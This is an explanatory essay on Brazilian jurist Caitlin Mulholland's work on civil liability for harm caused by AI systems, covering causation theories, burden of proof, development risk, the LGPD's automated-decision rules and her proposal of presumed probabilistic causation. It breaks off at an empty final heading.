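# Caitlin Mulholland on civil liability for artificial intelligence under Brazilian law

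## Who is Caitlin Mulholland, and what must a victim prove under Brazilian law?

Caitlin Sampaio Mulholland is a Brazilian jurist who works on data protection and on civil liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for a harm. She teaches at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio) and writes mainly in Portuguese. Much of her recent work concerns people harmed by artificial intelligence systems. These victims often cannot show how the system came to harm them or which of the companies behind it caused the harm, though under Brazilian law they ordinarily have to show such things. She also criticizes the liability chapter in PL 2338/2023, the AI bill that the Senate passed and sent to the Chamber of Deputies.

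Mulholland took her doctorate in civil law at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ). She is an associate professor in PUC-Rio's law department, coordinates Legalite, a research group on law and new technologies, and holds a research grant from CNPq, the federal science-funding council. She also teaches civil liability. PUC-Rio's *Edital de Seleção* (2026), a call for student teaching assistants, lists her and Marcelo Calixto as the professors in charge of that course. PUC-Rio's *Edital 2026* places her on the examining board of the professional master's degree in contemporary civil law. In April 2024 she organised a three-day seminar with 28 speakers, whose topics included liability for harm done by AI. According to PUC-Rio's *I International Seminar on Artificial Intelligence and Law* (2024), the seminar aimed to hold a public debate to prepare the way for AI regulation in Brazil.

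Her best-known theory predates all of this. In *A responsabilidade civil por presunção de causalidade* ("civil liability by presumption of causation"), she argued that a court may, under stated conditions, infer from probability a causal link that the victim cannot prove directly. She dates the book to 2009, but other sources cite it as 2010, including *A presunção do nexo causal*, a survey of such theories on the legal site Migalhas. She criticised the AI bill in a 2025 chapter. In May 2026, the journal *Revista Estudos Institucionais* published the fullest statement of her present position, *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (Mulholland, 2026), which compares the bill with the jurists' draft from which it began. She acknowledges in her first footnote that passages come from the 2025 chapter, so the chapter and the article are better read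 as two stages of one argument than as separate studies.

Mulholland and Ana Frazão, a scholar of commercial law, edited *Inteligência Artificial e Direito*, subtitled "ethics, regulation and responsibility", which was first published in 2019 and later expanded in a second edition. It has more than forty contributors, most of them Brazilian jurists, though the opening chapter is a technical introduction to AI. The second edition has 29 chapters. Eleven explain the technology and the means of controlling it, including one by Bruno Bioni and Maria Luciano on whether data-protection law could bring the precautionary principle into AI regulation. Another eleven concern the responsibility of those who build and use AI systems, covering competition law, employment, insurance and the duties of company directors as well as compensation for accidents. The remaining seven discuss particular uses, such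 as self-driving cars, stock trading, predictive policing and online prices that change with the buyer's location.

Mulholland wrote one chapter on liability for autonomous decisions and, with Isabella Frajhof, another on the right to an explanation under Brazil's General Data Protection Law (Law 13.709 of 2018, the LGPD). The volume's chapters differ on liability. Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, who open the part on responsibility, are more confident than Mulholland that existing civil law is adequate. Luciana Pedroso Xavier and Mayara Guibor Spaler propose using segregated assets to cover the harm.

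### Harm, causal link and ground of attribution

Brazilian jurists break a claim for compensation into elements, which a road accident can illustrate. A bakery's delivery van hits a cyclist at a crossing. She breaks her wrist, the bicycle is beyond repair, and she cannot work for two months.

The victim must first prove harm, which Mulholland calls indispensable because without it there is nothing to compensate, however badly the driver behaved. Material harm covers what the cyclist lost (the bicycle, the hospital bills) and what she would probably have earned in those two months. Non-material harm is the violation of some attribute of human dignity. Mulholland's examples are privacy, liberty, image and honour, and the cyclist's case would also involve bodily integrity. A person can therefore have a claim in Brazil without having lost any money, which matters in complaints about a cloned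 voice or a leaked medical record.

The causal link (*nexo causal*) is the legal connection between an act or activity and the harm. It determines both who must pay compensation and how far that duty extends. If a thief empties the cyclist's flat while she is in hospital, few people would hold the bakery liable for the stolen goods, even though she would have been at home had the van not hit her. The usual authority for that limit is Article 403 of the Civil Code, which confines compensation to losses and missed profits that are the "direct and immediate" effect of the breach. Its wording concerns a debtor who fails to perform an obligation, but jurists treat it as the general rule for accidents too.

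The phrase "direct and immediate" gives little guidance, and three theories compete to define it. Under the equivalence of conditions, anything the harm would not have happened without is a cause, so the burglary counts. *A presunção do nexo causal* repeats an old joke that, under this theory, the carpenter who made a bed would be liable for the adultery committed in it. Courts rarely use the theory in civil cases. Under adequate causation, an event counts as a cause if, looking back, events of that kind ordinarily produce results of that kind. Collisions ordinarily cause broken wrists, but not burglaries. The theory of direct and immediate harm, which is closest to the text of Article 403, at first excluded any harm that another event had helped to cause. Jurists found this too strict and replaced directness with necessity, so a more distant loss still counts if it follows necessarily from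 the original act. An infection of the broken wrist might then count.

In practice, judges mix the three theories, naming one but applying the reasoning of another. Some scholars complain about this, while others note that the vagueness tends to help victims. Adequate causation matters most to Mulholland because it already rests on a judgment of what is likely, and she bases her presumption on it.

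Besides harm and a causal link, there must be a legal reason why this defendant should bear the cost, which Mulholland calls the ground of attribution (*fator de atribuição*). The oldest ground is fault. Under the main clause of Article 927 of the Civil Code, whoever causes harm by a wrongful act, which here normally means an intentional or negligent one, must repair it. This is fault-based liability (*responsabilidade subjetiva*), and the cyclist can claim against the van driver on this basis if he was reading a message on his phone. She can also sue the bakery, because Article 932 makes employers liable for what their employees do at work. The bakery cannot escape liability by showing that it chose and supervised the driver carefully.

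Strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*) requires no proof of fault, and two rules of this kind recur in the debate about AI. One is the sole paragraph of Article 927, which imposes strict liability in cases specified by statute and wherever the defendant's normal activity, by its nature, creates a risk to the rights of others. If the bakery van were instead a petrol tanker that exploded at the crossing, the haulier might have to pay even if it had maintained the tanker perfectly, because carrying petrol is dangerous. The paragraph doesn't list risky activities, so judges decide which ones qualify. This makes the rule flexible but hard to predict.

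The other rule is Article 12 of the Consumer Protection Code (Law 8.078 of 1990, the Consumer Code). If the van's brakes failed because of a design flaw, the manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault. The same rule applies to producers, builders and importers. It also covers defects in manufacture and packaging, and inadequate information about a product's use and risks. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people may legitimately expect, given factors such as when it went on the market. The cyclist never bought the van, but the Consumer Code treats everyone injured by a defective product as a consumer for this purpose. Article 14 applies a similar rule to services.

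Brazilian law also has an intermediate arrangement called presumed fault. Liability still depends on fault, but the court assumes it unless the defendant proves otherwise. A defendant can therefore avoid liability by proving that it took proper care, which is not a defence under strict liability.

### Who has to prove what

Article 373 of the Civil Procedure Code sets the ordinary burden of proof. The claimant must prove the facts on which the right depends, and the defendant must prove any fact that blocks, changes or extinguishes it. The cyclist suing the careless driver must therefore prove her injuries, the collision that caused them and the driver's glance at his phone. If the evidence leaves the judge in doubt about whether he glanced at it, she loses. If the driver says that she rode through a red light, he must prove it.

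In a claim against the haulier, the phone no longer matters, but she must still prove the harm and its connection with the haulier's risky activity. Her position is stronger against the manufacturer, because under Article 12 a manufacturer escapes liability only if it proves that it did not put the product on the market, that the product had no defect, or that the accident was entirely the fault of the consumer or a third party. Even then, someone must still connect the injury with the brakes. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault but still requires proof of a causal link. That requirement is easy to forget when people propose strict liability as the answer to AI, and it explains why Mulholland gives so much attention to causation.

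Several statutes let a judge go further and reverse the burden of proof, so that the defendant must disprove what the victim would otherwise have to prove. The Consumer Code allows this where the consumer's account is plausible or where the consumer is at a disadvantage in obtaining evidence. Article 42 of the LGPD allows it on similar grounds for people whose data was mishandled, and also where producing proof would be excessively burdensome for them. Mulholland explains both rules as ways to prevent victims of unjust harm from going uncompensated merely because they can't obtain the evidence.

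However, she quotes only the general rule of Article 373, and the paragraphs that follow it deserve more attention than she gives them. The first lets a judge in any civil case, not just one involving a consumer or data subject, shift the burden of proof by a reasoned decision when proof is impossible or excessively difficult for one side, or much easier for the other. The second forbids the shift when the party receiving the burden would find it impossible or excessively difficult to meet. Brazil therefore already has a general remedy for unequal access to evidence, and any special rule for AI has to be compared with it. But the remedy may fail when a company cannot itself explain why its system produced a given output, because the company can then invoke the second paragraph.

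### Private law read through the Constitution

Each of these rules reflects a view of how willing a court should be to help the cyclist, and on that question Mulholland belongs to the school Brazilians call civil-constitutional law. Its members hold that judges should read the Civil Code in the light of the 1988 Constitution and apply constitutional principles directly to dealings between private persons. The older private law mainly protected property and the freedom to contract. In the programme for Mulholland's research line, PUC-Rio writes that this protection of an individualistic autonomy "gives way to the integral protection of human dignity". Tepedino, one of the school's leading figures, adds social rights and distributive justice to the values that should guide how judges read the Code.

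Solidarity and full compensation (*reparação integral*) are the main principles of liability law. Solidarity, which the Constitution lists among the aims of the Republic, supports the idea that victims should not simply be left to bear a loss when others created the risk and profited from it. Full compensation means that the victim should recover the whole of the harm. Article 944 of the Civil Code also supports this principle by measuring compensation by the extent of the harm, though it lets a judge reduce the sum when the harm is far out of proportion to the gravity of the fault.

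The jurist Orlando Gomes described the resulting change as a turn from the wrongful act to the unjust harm. The central question used to be what the defendant had done wrong, and is now whether it is fair that the victim should bear the loss. According to Anderson Schreiber, whom *A presunção do nexo causal* quotes at length, fault used to act as a filter that kept many claims out of court. As strict liability spread, fault gradually lost this role and the causal link took it over, and then judges began to relax the causal link as well.

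Mulholland starts from this point. A heading in her chapter on autonomous systems in Frazão and Mulholland lists the injustice of the harm and social solidarity alongside development risk, the risk that science could not detect when a product went on the market. In her 2026 article, Mulholland also argues for a broader idea of harm, using the example of an automated credit system that systematically refuses loans to people of a certain ethnic origin. Each refusal looks minor on its own and may be hard to trace to discrimination, but together they seriously violate fundamental rights. She wants legislators and courts to recognise injuries that become visible only at scale. Her proposal fits the turn towards unjust harm well, but it helps individual applicants less, because they must still connect a single refusal to the system's bias.

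The constitutional principles support her sympathy for the victim, but they do not settle which of several possible defendants should pay or whether Congress needs to legislate. Tepedino uses the same method but disagrees with her about legislation. In a 2019 passage that Mulholland quotes, he and Guia Silva argued that an interpreter who looks to the values of the legal order can usually answer new questions with the existing rules, except where new legislation proves indispensable.

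## Who answers for an automated decision, and what must the affected person be told?

Suppose a Brazilian bank replaces its loan officers for small loans with a scoring system bought from a software company. The system learns from the bank's old repayment records and soon refuses most applicants of one ethnic origin. Nobody at either company chose that result, and perhaps nobody noticed it. Mulholland gives this credit example, though I have added some details. She asks who must pay for such harm in her work on liability, and she also considers what the affected people are entitled to find out in her work on data protection.

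### Imputing a decision that no one took

To impute an act to someone is to treat it legally as their own. Article 186 of the Civil Code defines a wrongful act as a voluntary or careless act or omission that violates another person's right and causes harm. This definition assumes a person who meant to do something or failed to take care. If a loan officer had rejected an applicant because of her surname, a court could impute the refusal to the officer, and the bank would answer for it as employer. When the scoring system makes the decision instead, there is no officer to whom a court could impute the refusal.

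Cadorim, Giolo Junior and Saraiva argue that the classical model of civil liability requires voluntary human conduct, a linear chain of causes and an identifiable agent, and that it fails when algorithms are opaque and many parties contribute to their behavior. Ribeiro (2022), in a master's dissertation at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, attributes the problem to machine learning in particular. A system that learns from its own experience can respond in ways its programmer could not predict, which weakens the causal link between the original programming and the harm.

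Mulholland's 2019 chapter, subtitled "autonomy, imputability and responsibility", concerns cases in which a business leaves the whole decision to a machine. In 2026 she called the resulting injury algorithmic harm (*dano algorítmico*). She reserves the term for harm that arises from the system's autonomous operation, where the algorithm determines the result rather than merely carrying out a human decision. She writes that such harm comes from the rules that set what the system optimises, the patterns it learned from training data and the inferences it draws independently.

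People choose what a system optimises, though, and usually what data it learns from. The bank decided to minimise defaults and to train on its old records. People therefore still made decisions in this example, but they made them earlier, and nobody decided to refuse this particular applicant. Ribeiro complains that legal scholars often write as if they faced robots with human capacities and exceptional autonomy. She cites Carlos Affonso Souza and Vinicius Padrão, who liken this fascination to the eighteenth-century "Turk", a chess-playing automaton with a man hidden inside. Mulholland's definition is open to a milder form of the same complaint.

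A São Paulo case that Mulholland discusses supports the same conclusion. A professional voice-over artist sued a shopping centre's association of shopkeepers over advertising made with Microsoft Azure, which he said had used his voice without permission. The trial judge dismissed the claim because AI had generated the voice. In October 2024 the state's Court of Justice annulled that judgment and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. It reasoned that generative systems work from databases of existing expression and do not create original output on their own, so whoever uses a commercial tool still has a duty of care. Mulholland presents the case as an example of algorithmic harm, but the court reached its result by treating the system as a tool that someone used, which her definition excludes.

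Some jurists have considered making the system itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. It dropped the idea in 2020, noting that harm from AI almost always results from someone building, using or interfering with the system. Pasqualotto and Scalzilli (2020), in *Desafios para regulação jurídica dos processos decisórios autônomos*, saw some merit in electronic personality if insurance or a compensation fund backed it, because the victim would then be paid. Faria (2022) takes the opposite view in *A Responsabilidade Civil na Inteligência Artificial*, a dissertation that Mulholland supervised at PUC-Rio. Drawing on the jurist Eduardo Nunes de Souza, not on Mulholland, Faria objects that a machine owns nothing. Someone would have to give it assets, and the businesses behind it could then use it to shield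 themselves from liability. That objection seems right for the credit example, where the bank and the software company have money and the scoring program has none.

### Development risk as a reason to pay

In a passage of the 2019 chapter that Faria quotes at length, Mulholland suggests reviving the idea of development risk to justify liability for businesses that develop or exploit AI. Producers normally raise development risk as a defence, arguing that they cannot answer for dangers nobody could have known about. The usual example is thalidomide, which doctors in several countries, including Brazil, prescribed to pregnant women before anyone knew that it shortened the limbs of the fetus.

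She first takes the theory apart. A product that is not in principle defective causes harm; neither supplier nor consumer could technically have recognised the danger at the time; and later technical progress reveals a defect. She then rewrites these elements for autonomous systems and adds a requirement of her own, the last in this list:

1. The harm has a causal connection with an AI system.
2. When the system was first programmed, it was virtually impossible to foresee that using it could cause the harm.
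3. The system's autonomous learning, without human interference, actually harms someone.
4. No human can explain the process that led the system to the harmful decision.

These conditions alone describe a misfortune that nobody could foresee, which could equally be a reason to leave the loss with the person harmed. Mulholland bases the duty to pay on the constitutional principle of social solidarity. Pasqualotto and Scalzilli argue on more economic grounds that businesses earn money from these products and can insure themselves or add the cost of accidents to the price, and that a business that expects to pay has a reason to sell only safe products. Faria also quotes Mulholland in support of insurance and similar schemes as a complement to liability, though Mulholland says only that such solutions "at first" seem the most technically suitable.

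Mulholland writes that the elements of development risk can help to create a theory for AI, but her proposal is incomplete. One difficulty is that "development" originally referred to advances in science, while she applies it to changes in the system itself. Thalidomide was dangerous from the first tablet, and doctors recognised the danger only as science advanced. In Mulholland's version, the danger may not exist until the system has learned something new. This fits a scoring system that keeps retraining on recent loans. A system whose training ended before it was sold is closer to thalidomide, because whatever pattern it follows was already in it.

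### Is an unpredictable system a development risk?

Brazilian jurists disagree about whether the Consumer Code makes producers liable for development risks. Tepedino, whom Faria cites, argues that it does not. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people can legitimately expect, and nobody can expect protection from an unknown danger. The product is therefore harmful but not defective, so the claim lacks an essential element. Tepedino concedes that the Code is unclear and thinks the legislature should settle the matter.

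But none of the three defences that Article 12 allows the producer mentions the state of scientific knowledge. In 2020 the Third Panel of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for questions of federal statute, also rejected that defence in a case about a medicine. The panel held that a risk no one could know at launch is a defect present "since the moment of the product's conception". It classed the event as *fortuito interno*, an accident that is part of the supplier's own business and so does not excuse the supplier. This supports Mulholland's position, though one panel's ruling on a drug does not settle the law for software. The reasoning is also hard to apply to a system that acquired its harmful behaviour after release, unless a court treats the decision to let it keep learning as the defect.

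Chiara de Teffé and Filipe Medon's chapter in Frazão and Mulholland examines AI liability when company directors use AI in business decisions, so it is more relevant to the bank's board than to the refused applicant. Medon shares Mulholland's premise about autonomy. In a book that Faria quotes, he calls AI creative because it can reach results that its makers could neither achieve nor predict. On development risk, however, he and de Teffé report the opposing view of some scholars, who would release the supplier because the defect was absolutely unknowable at the present state of the art. They do not defend this view themselves. Mulholland cites their work in 2026, when she asks whether the AI bill offers effective solutions for harm done by autonomous systems.

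A more damaging objection is that producers should pay but AI does not involve a development risk. Pasqualotto and Scalzilli argue that AI solves problems efficiently because it behaves autonomously, so developers know beforehand that its behaviour is unpredictable. Carlos Edison do Rego Monteiro Filho and Nelson Rosenvald, also quoted by Faria, conclude that a producer should not have the development-risk defence where it was foreseeable that unforeseeable developments would occur. Bruno Miragem reaches a similar conclusion through the Consumer Code, under which the risks people reasonably expect from a product help determine whether it is defective. He argues that since everyone knows these systems decide without prior instructions, harm from a misread situation is an expected risk and can itself show a defect.

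The objection is weaker than it first seems. A drug company also knows that new medicines sometimes have undiscovered side effects. If that general knowledge were enough to rule out a development risk, thalidomide would not have been one either, and the category would be almost empty. The objectors can, however, draw a fairly good distinction between the two cases. Nobody sells a medicine for its unknown side effects, whereas businesses buy AI systems precisely because they reach conclusions that no one programmed. A supplier who builds in that ability and charges for it has a weak case for calling the consequences unexpected.

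Pasqualotto and Scalzilli wrote in 2020 that systems may show discriminatory patterns because they learn from data that reflect imperfect human behaviour. A bank that trains a credit-scoring system on old loan records today has therefore had ample warning. The harm is foreseeable, so Mulholland's 2019 theory does not fit the credit example she chose in 2026. Foreseeability helps the applicant, since she can argue that the system was defective or the bank careless.

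She could also invoke other rules. Pasqualotto and Scalzilli find at least three grounds for strict liability in existing law: the risk clause of Article 927 of the Civil Code, Article 12 of the Consumer Code and Article 931 of the Civil Code. Article 931 makes businesses liable without fault for harm caused by "products put into circulation" and does not mention a defect. Most Brazilian scholars dislike it, either because they think Article 12 already covers the same cases or because it would impose almost unlimited liability. Pasqualotto and Scalzilli welcome its breadth, partly because it also applies outside consumer relations, such as when one company supplies AI to another.

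So the practical need for development risk is smaller than the 2019 passage suggests, but it doesn't disappear. Cadorim and colleagues regard the risk clause of Article 927 as the main route available, but criticize it for giving judges no adequate criteria to distinguish kinds of AI risk. Mulholland's requirement that no human can explain the decision could be one such criterion. It would also partly answer Ribeiro's objection to treating AI as a single thing when its uses differ so much in complexity and danger. Faria proposes a related division, with fault-based liability kept for simple systems, where someone can find out who made the mistake, and a stricter regime for complex, highly autonomous ones.

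### What Article 20 of the LGPD requires

The refused applicant needs to learn how the bank reached its decision before she sues anyone. Mulholland wrote about sensitive data and discrimination in 2018, the year Brazil enacted the LGPD. The law classes racial or ethnic origin as sensitive personal data and sets stricter conditions for using it. Its non-discrimination principle also forbids processing personal data for "unlawful or abusive" discriminatory purposes.

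That wording leaves two doubts. The adjectives imply that some differentiation is lawful, as it must be for lenders to separate good risks from bad. The word "purposes" is a bigger problem, because the bank's purpose was to avoid defaults. Read literally, the prohibition might not cover a system that has a discriminatory effect but was built for a legitimate purpose. A judge who reads private law through the Constitution, as Mulholland's school recommends, would probably look at the effect, but the text does not require it.

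Article 20 gives a person the right to request a review of decisions that affect her interests and are made solely by automated processing of personal data, expressly including decisions that define her credit profile. If she asks, the company must also give her clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, subject to commercial and industrial secrecy. If the company withholds this information because it is secret, the national data-protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

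Mulholland and Isabella Frajhof, in their chapter on machine learning, discuss these provisions as a right to explanation. They write that learning systems can make decisions without any human interference, so the law needs controls to prevent or reduce discrimination and abuse in the use of personal data. Article 20 itself, however, refers to "information" about "criteria" and "procedures" and never uses the word "explanation". Nearly half of the chapter covers criticisms of the claim that the European Union's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, contains such a right, and what those criticisms might mean for interpreting the Brazilian law. Faria, who sees the GDPR as a strong influence on Article 20, says that the Brazilian law expressly provides for the right.

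The difference matters to someone whose application a bank has refused. The bank could describe its criteria in general terms (income, repayment history, place of residence) and claim to have complied. A fuller explanation would tell the applicant which of these counted against her and what would have changed the outcome. The words "clear and adequate" favour the fuller reading, since a list of factors that fits every customer is hardly adequate to the one who asks. But if no human can reconstruct the decision, as Mulholland's theory of liability supposes, the bank cannot give that explanation. This connects Mulholland's two lines of work, because the less a company can explain, the stronger the case for making it pay without proof of fault.

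Another weak point is that Article 20 covers only decisions made "solely" by automated processing. If a bank employee approves every score with a click, the bank can say that a person made the decision and that the article does not apply. Article 20 also does not say what a review must consist of or when it must change the decision.

Article 20 also doesn't say who must carry out the review. The version enacted in 2018 required review "by a natural person", but Law 13.853 of 2019 removed those words. Congress tried to restore human review in a new paragraph, which the president vetoed, partly because of its effect on credit-risk analysis. The bank may therefore answer the applicant's request with a second automated decision. It is doubtful that running the same data through the same system would satisfy Article 20, since that would merely repeat the decision. The data-protection scholar Danilo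 Doneda and a co-author argue that efficiency is not the only reason to require human intervention, which in some cases can be an ethical component in its own right. Their argument supports restoring the 2018 wording, but the current statute doesn't require human review.

### The refused applicant's position

Brazilian law had already gone furthest in the field of credit. Law 12.414 of 2011, on credit registers, lets registered people learn the main elements and criteria of a risk assessment and request review of decisions made exclusively by automated means. In 2014 the STJ applied the law in Tema 710, a leading case on credit scoring. The court held that companies may score consumers without their consent, but must tell those who ask where the data came from and which personal information counted toward the score.

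Putting these rules together, the applicant can ask the bank for:

- the sources of the data behind her score
- the personal information that the system took into account
- the criteria and procedures it used
- a review of the refusal

She can also have errors in her records corrected. The bank can probably withhold the formula and the weights by pleading secrecy. These rules don't entitle her to other applicants' results either, and without those she can't see that people of her origin fare worse. Article 20 allows the authority to audit for this kind of discrimination, but only after a company has pleaded secrecy, and even then the authority "may" act but doesn't have to. A bank that gives a vague answer instead of pleading secrecy might never be audited.

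Tema 710 gives the affected person several possible defendants. Where a company abuses credit scoring, the court allowed strict and joint liability for the provider of the scoring service, the operator of the database, the source of the data and the business that consulted the score, so she can claim the whole sum from any of them. A software company that only sold the bank its system is not clearly on that list. To hold it liable, she would need to rely on Article 931, the Consumer Code or Mulholland's argument that those who develop AI should be liable along with those who exploit it.

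The grounds of liability in Tema 710 are narrower than the list of defendants. The court mentioned the use of excessive or sensitive information, and refusals that resulted from incorrect or outdated data. A system that recorded ethnic origin would plainly qualify. But a system might instead use postcodes that closely track ethnic origin and are accurate, up to date and not sensitive in themselves. The applicant could argue that the LGPD extends its protection of sensitive data to any processing that reveals such data and may harm the person. The bank would answer that its system only predicted default and revealed nothing about her origin. Neither statute settles this dispute, which is the most likely one to arise because few lenders would enter ethnicity as a variable.

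Her own loss may also be too small to justify a lawsuit, especially if another bank lent to her the following week. Mulholland calls such injuries "microlesions" and takes them as evidence of how much collective harm matters with AI. Under Brazilian procedure, prosecutors can bring a public civil action on behalf of a whole group. Pasqualotto and Scalzilli recount that in 2018 the Public Prosecutor's Office of Rio de Janeiro brought one against an online travel company that it accused of changing prices and availability according to the customer's location. A prosecutor could seek the bank's records for thousands of applications and compare refusals by ethnic origin, which no single applicant could do. If the action succeeded, an applicant who wanted compensation for herself would still have to show that the system had wronged her.

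## How could a victim prove that an AI system caused the harm?

To win compensation for herself, the refused applicant must prove that she was denied the loan because of the scoring system's bias, and not because of her income or an old debt. Mulholland's theory of presumed causation is meant for claimants who cannot prove this.

### From what usually happens to what happened

Judges often infer facts that nobody can prove directly. Article 375 of the Civil Procedure Code requires them to draw on common experience of what ordinarily happens, and on technical experience unless the point needs an expert. In 2021 the regional labour court of Rio Grande do Sul reasoned this way about a meatpacking worker with Covid-19. Nobody could prove scientifically where he had caught it. But contagion at the plant was very likely, and the employer had not shown that it took the available precautions, so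 the court presumed that he caught it at work.

Mulholland argues that a claimant may prove the causal link by probability, since adequate causation already relies on a judgment of what is likely. According to *A presunção do nexo causal*, she allows this presumption of causation in strict liability for risky activities and in mass harm. In the first field, the claimant must have suffered actual harm, the defendant's activity must be risky, and direct proof of the link must be objectively impossible. A mere obstacle to obtaining evidence does not meet the last condition, though the survey seems to accept a very high degree of difficulty. In mass harm, several causes usually operate together and the effects spread over many places and years. The nature of the harm therefore makes proof difficult, and victims can rely on the presumption in a collective action.

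In *A relativização do nexo de causalidade e a responsabilização da indústria* (2016), Eugênio Facchini Neto, a judge and law professor in Rio Grande do Sul, gives a less strict version of Mulholland's conditions, in which "considerable difficulty" of proof is enough. The difference matters for AI because proof about an opaque system is nearly always difficult but not always impossible.

Once the conditions are met, the judge looks for similar cases and counts how often the harm accompanies the activity. If the probability is above 50%, the judge may presume that the activity caused the harm. Mulholland prefers this statistical probability, which rests on calculation and expert evidence, to what she calls logical probability, the judge's own sense of what is likely. She considers the latter too dependent on who is judging. The labour court's reasoning about the meatpacking worker fell short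 of her standard because the court cited a high likelihood but no figures. The survey's main reservation is that her method needs many similar cases, which claimants often won't have.

Two related theories deal with doubt about who caused a harm. Under alternative causation, if one member of a group must have caused the harm but nobody can tell which, every member is liable for all of it. An example is a parade in Rio Grande do Sul where a man in a group dressed as hunters fired a live round. Under market-share liability, makers of an interchangeable product each pay in proportion to their sales. California's Supreme Court adopted this approach in 1980 for DES, a hormone given to pregnant women. Mulholland's presumption can also help a claimant who does not know whether the suspected activity caused her harm at all.

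### Ten deaths per thousand users

Otavio Luiz Rodrigues Junior, who teaches civil law at the University of São Paulo, argues in *Nexo causal probabilístico* (2016) that Brazilian jurists should give up the idea of a probabilistic causal link. He never names Mulholland, but he summarises a position that closely resembles hers, without saying whose it is. That position presumes causation for dangerous activities and justifies the presumption by full compensation, human dignity and social solidarity.

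Rodrigues Junior considers a "probabilistic causal link" a contradiction in terms. In his account, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov turned causation into a special case of probability, in which one event makes the next 100% certain. This is the weakest part of his article, because Kolmogorov's axioms govern how probabilities combine and do not define causes. One event can accompany another with certainty without causing it, as when two trains always leave a station together. A judge can also put the probability that a drug killed a patient at 90% without believing in partial causation, because the figure expresses how confident the judge can be that it did. Rodrigues Junior would, though, accept the label "liability by presumption", which is close to the title of Mulholland's book.

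Rodrigues Junior's example is more troublesome for Mulholland. A patient takes a medicine for two years and dies, and experts cannot establish that the medicine killed him. Statistics show that 10 of every 1,000 users died of the same cause. Rodrigues Junior says other people's deaths cannot establish what caused this one. Likewise, he says, hundreds of deaths after a surgical procedure do not prove that the next patient died of it.

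He gives no figure for people who never took the medicine, and without one the 10 deaths show very little. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in every 1,000 comparable non-users dies of the same cause. About 1 of the 10 deaths among users would then have happened anyway and 9 are excess deaths, so the probability that the medicine killed a given user who died is 90%. If 8 in every 1,000 non-users die that way, only 2 of the 10 deaths are excess and the probability falls to 20%. The general formula is

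(deaths among users − deaths among non-users) ÷ deaths among users,

with both groups the same size. The result passes 50% only when the medicine more than doubles the risk. The two groups must also be alike in other respects. If doctors prescribe the medicine mainly to people who are already very ill, the illness may explain the excess.

The outcome therefore depends on which probability has to exceed 50%. The chance that a user will die this way is 1% in both versions of the example, and a court that applied the threshold to that number would dismiss almost every claim against a drug company. The chance that the medicine caused a death that has already happened is 90% in one version and 20% in the other. *A presunção do nexo causal* describes Mulholland's test in both ways. It first has the judge measure how often the effect follows when the cause is present (1%). It then applies the threshold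 to the probability that the activity produced the harm (90% or 20%), and only this second description makes sense as a rule of proof.

That version also answers Rodrigues Junior's argument that the dead man's tailor could count as a probable cause, since every event has some probability of producing any effect. A tailor's customers presumably die no more often than anyone else, so the excess is zero.

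### Should group statistics decide one person's claim?

Even at 90%, one user in ten died of something else, and no calculation identifies which one. Facchini Neto answers this objection with the example of smoking and lung disease. Medical research attributes some diseases to smoking in 80 to 90% of cases. If 100 patients sue separately and each must exclude every other cause, all 100 lose, although smoking made 80 to 90 of them ill. Courts would then wrong the large majority to spare the tobacco company from paying the other 10 to 20. Facchini Neto would also consider whether the patient smoked heavily for years, had relatives with the disease or belonged to another risk group. Such facts can put a patient's probability well above or below the group's average, which partly answers the complaint that statistics describe only other people.

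The same reasoning helps victims much less when the added risk is small. Facchini Neto's chapter in *Estudos de Direito, Desenvolvimento e Novas Tecnologias* (2020) takes an example from the legal scholars Ariel Porat and Alex Stein, in which a factory's radiation raises local cancer rates by 25%. If 100 people would have fallen ill anyway, 125 now do, so the chance that the factory caused any one case is 20%. Under a 50% threshold, the factory pays nobody, though it made 25 people ill. Compensating each victim in proportion to the probability would avoid this, and the chapter describes English judgments that moved in that direction. The problem is likely to be common with AI, because a widely used system can slightly raise a risk for millions of people.

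Rodrigues Junior's third objection is to Mulholland's use of social solidarity to justify placing the loss on whoever was best able to avoid it, even when the victim cannot prove the causal link beyond dispute. He thinks solidarity and dignity are too broad to justify this. In his view, civil liability would become a way of redistributing income, or a compulsory insurance scheme paid for by businesses, and if Brazil wants that, its legislature should create it. He is right that solidarity cannot yield a rule as specific as Mulholland's. It would support paying the factory's neighbours at 20% just as well as paying the drug user at 90%, so it doesn't explain why the line lies at 50%. Article 375 is a narrower and safer basis, at least for inferring a link that the evidence makes more likely than not.

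The Rio Grande do Sul Court of Justice tried something similar in December 2018. With Facchini Neto as reporting judge, it presumed that smoking had caused a man's death and ordered a cigarette company to pay according to its average market share. The STJ reversed the judgment in 2020 on grounds unrelated to statistics. It held that the product was not defective and that people smoke by free choice. Mulholland had taken the same view of tobacco in her book.

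### Algorithmic causation

In 2026 Mulholland proposed applying the presumption to AI. She says judges may rely on common experience where no specific rule exists. The 1973 procedural code contained that restriction, but the current Article 375 does not, so courts have a little more freedom than she says.

She calls the causal relation between the working of an algorithmic system and the harm it produces algorithmic causation, and describes the concept as still under construction. It responds to chains of events that are not linear. She proposes that courts consider:

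- the statistical probability that a given configuration of the system produces a given category of harm
- how foreseeable the risk was when the system was developed or operated
- how much each developer, supplier and operator contributed to the result

The first criterion is ambiguous in the same way as the drug example, and here Mulholland's wording favours the less useful meaning, the probability that a system will cause a harm. Courts need the probability that the system caused the injury that occurred. If a configuration harms one user in 100,000, the first probability is only 0.001%, but it may still be almost certain that the system caused that one user's injury.

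Foreseeability is an old criterion in this field. Johannes von Kries, the German physiologist behind the best-known version of adequate causation, judged an agent by what he knew or could have known, as Rodrigues Junior recounts. But the criterion is hard to reconcile with Mulholland's 2019 argument from development risk, which applies when the harm was virtually impossible to foresee. A victim who shows that the harm was that hard to foresee has a weaker case under the 2026 criterion. Each agent's contribution helps a court divide the damages once causation has been shown, but it does not help the victim prove that the system caused the harm.

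Mulholland also considers a more radical option, which she calls risk-sharing. The claimant would have to prove her harm and prove that the defendant created a risk of that harm. The court would not ask what actually caused the harm, only whether it was typical of the activity. This differs from a presumption of causation, which a company can rebut by showing that something else caused the injury. Under risk-sharing, that evidence might be irrelevant. Mulholland presents the two options together, but a legislature would have to choose between them.

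### Stochastic liability

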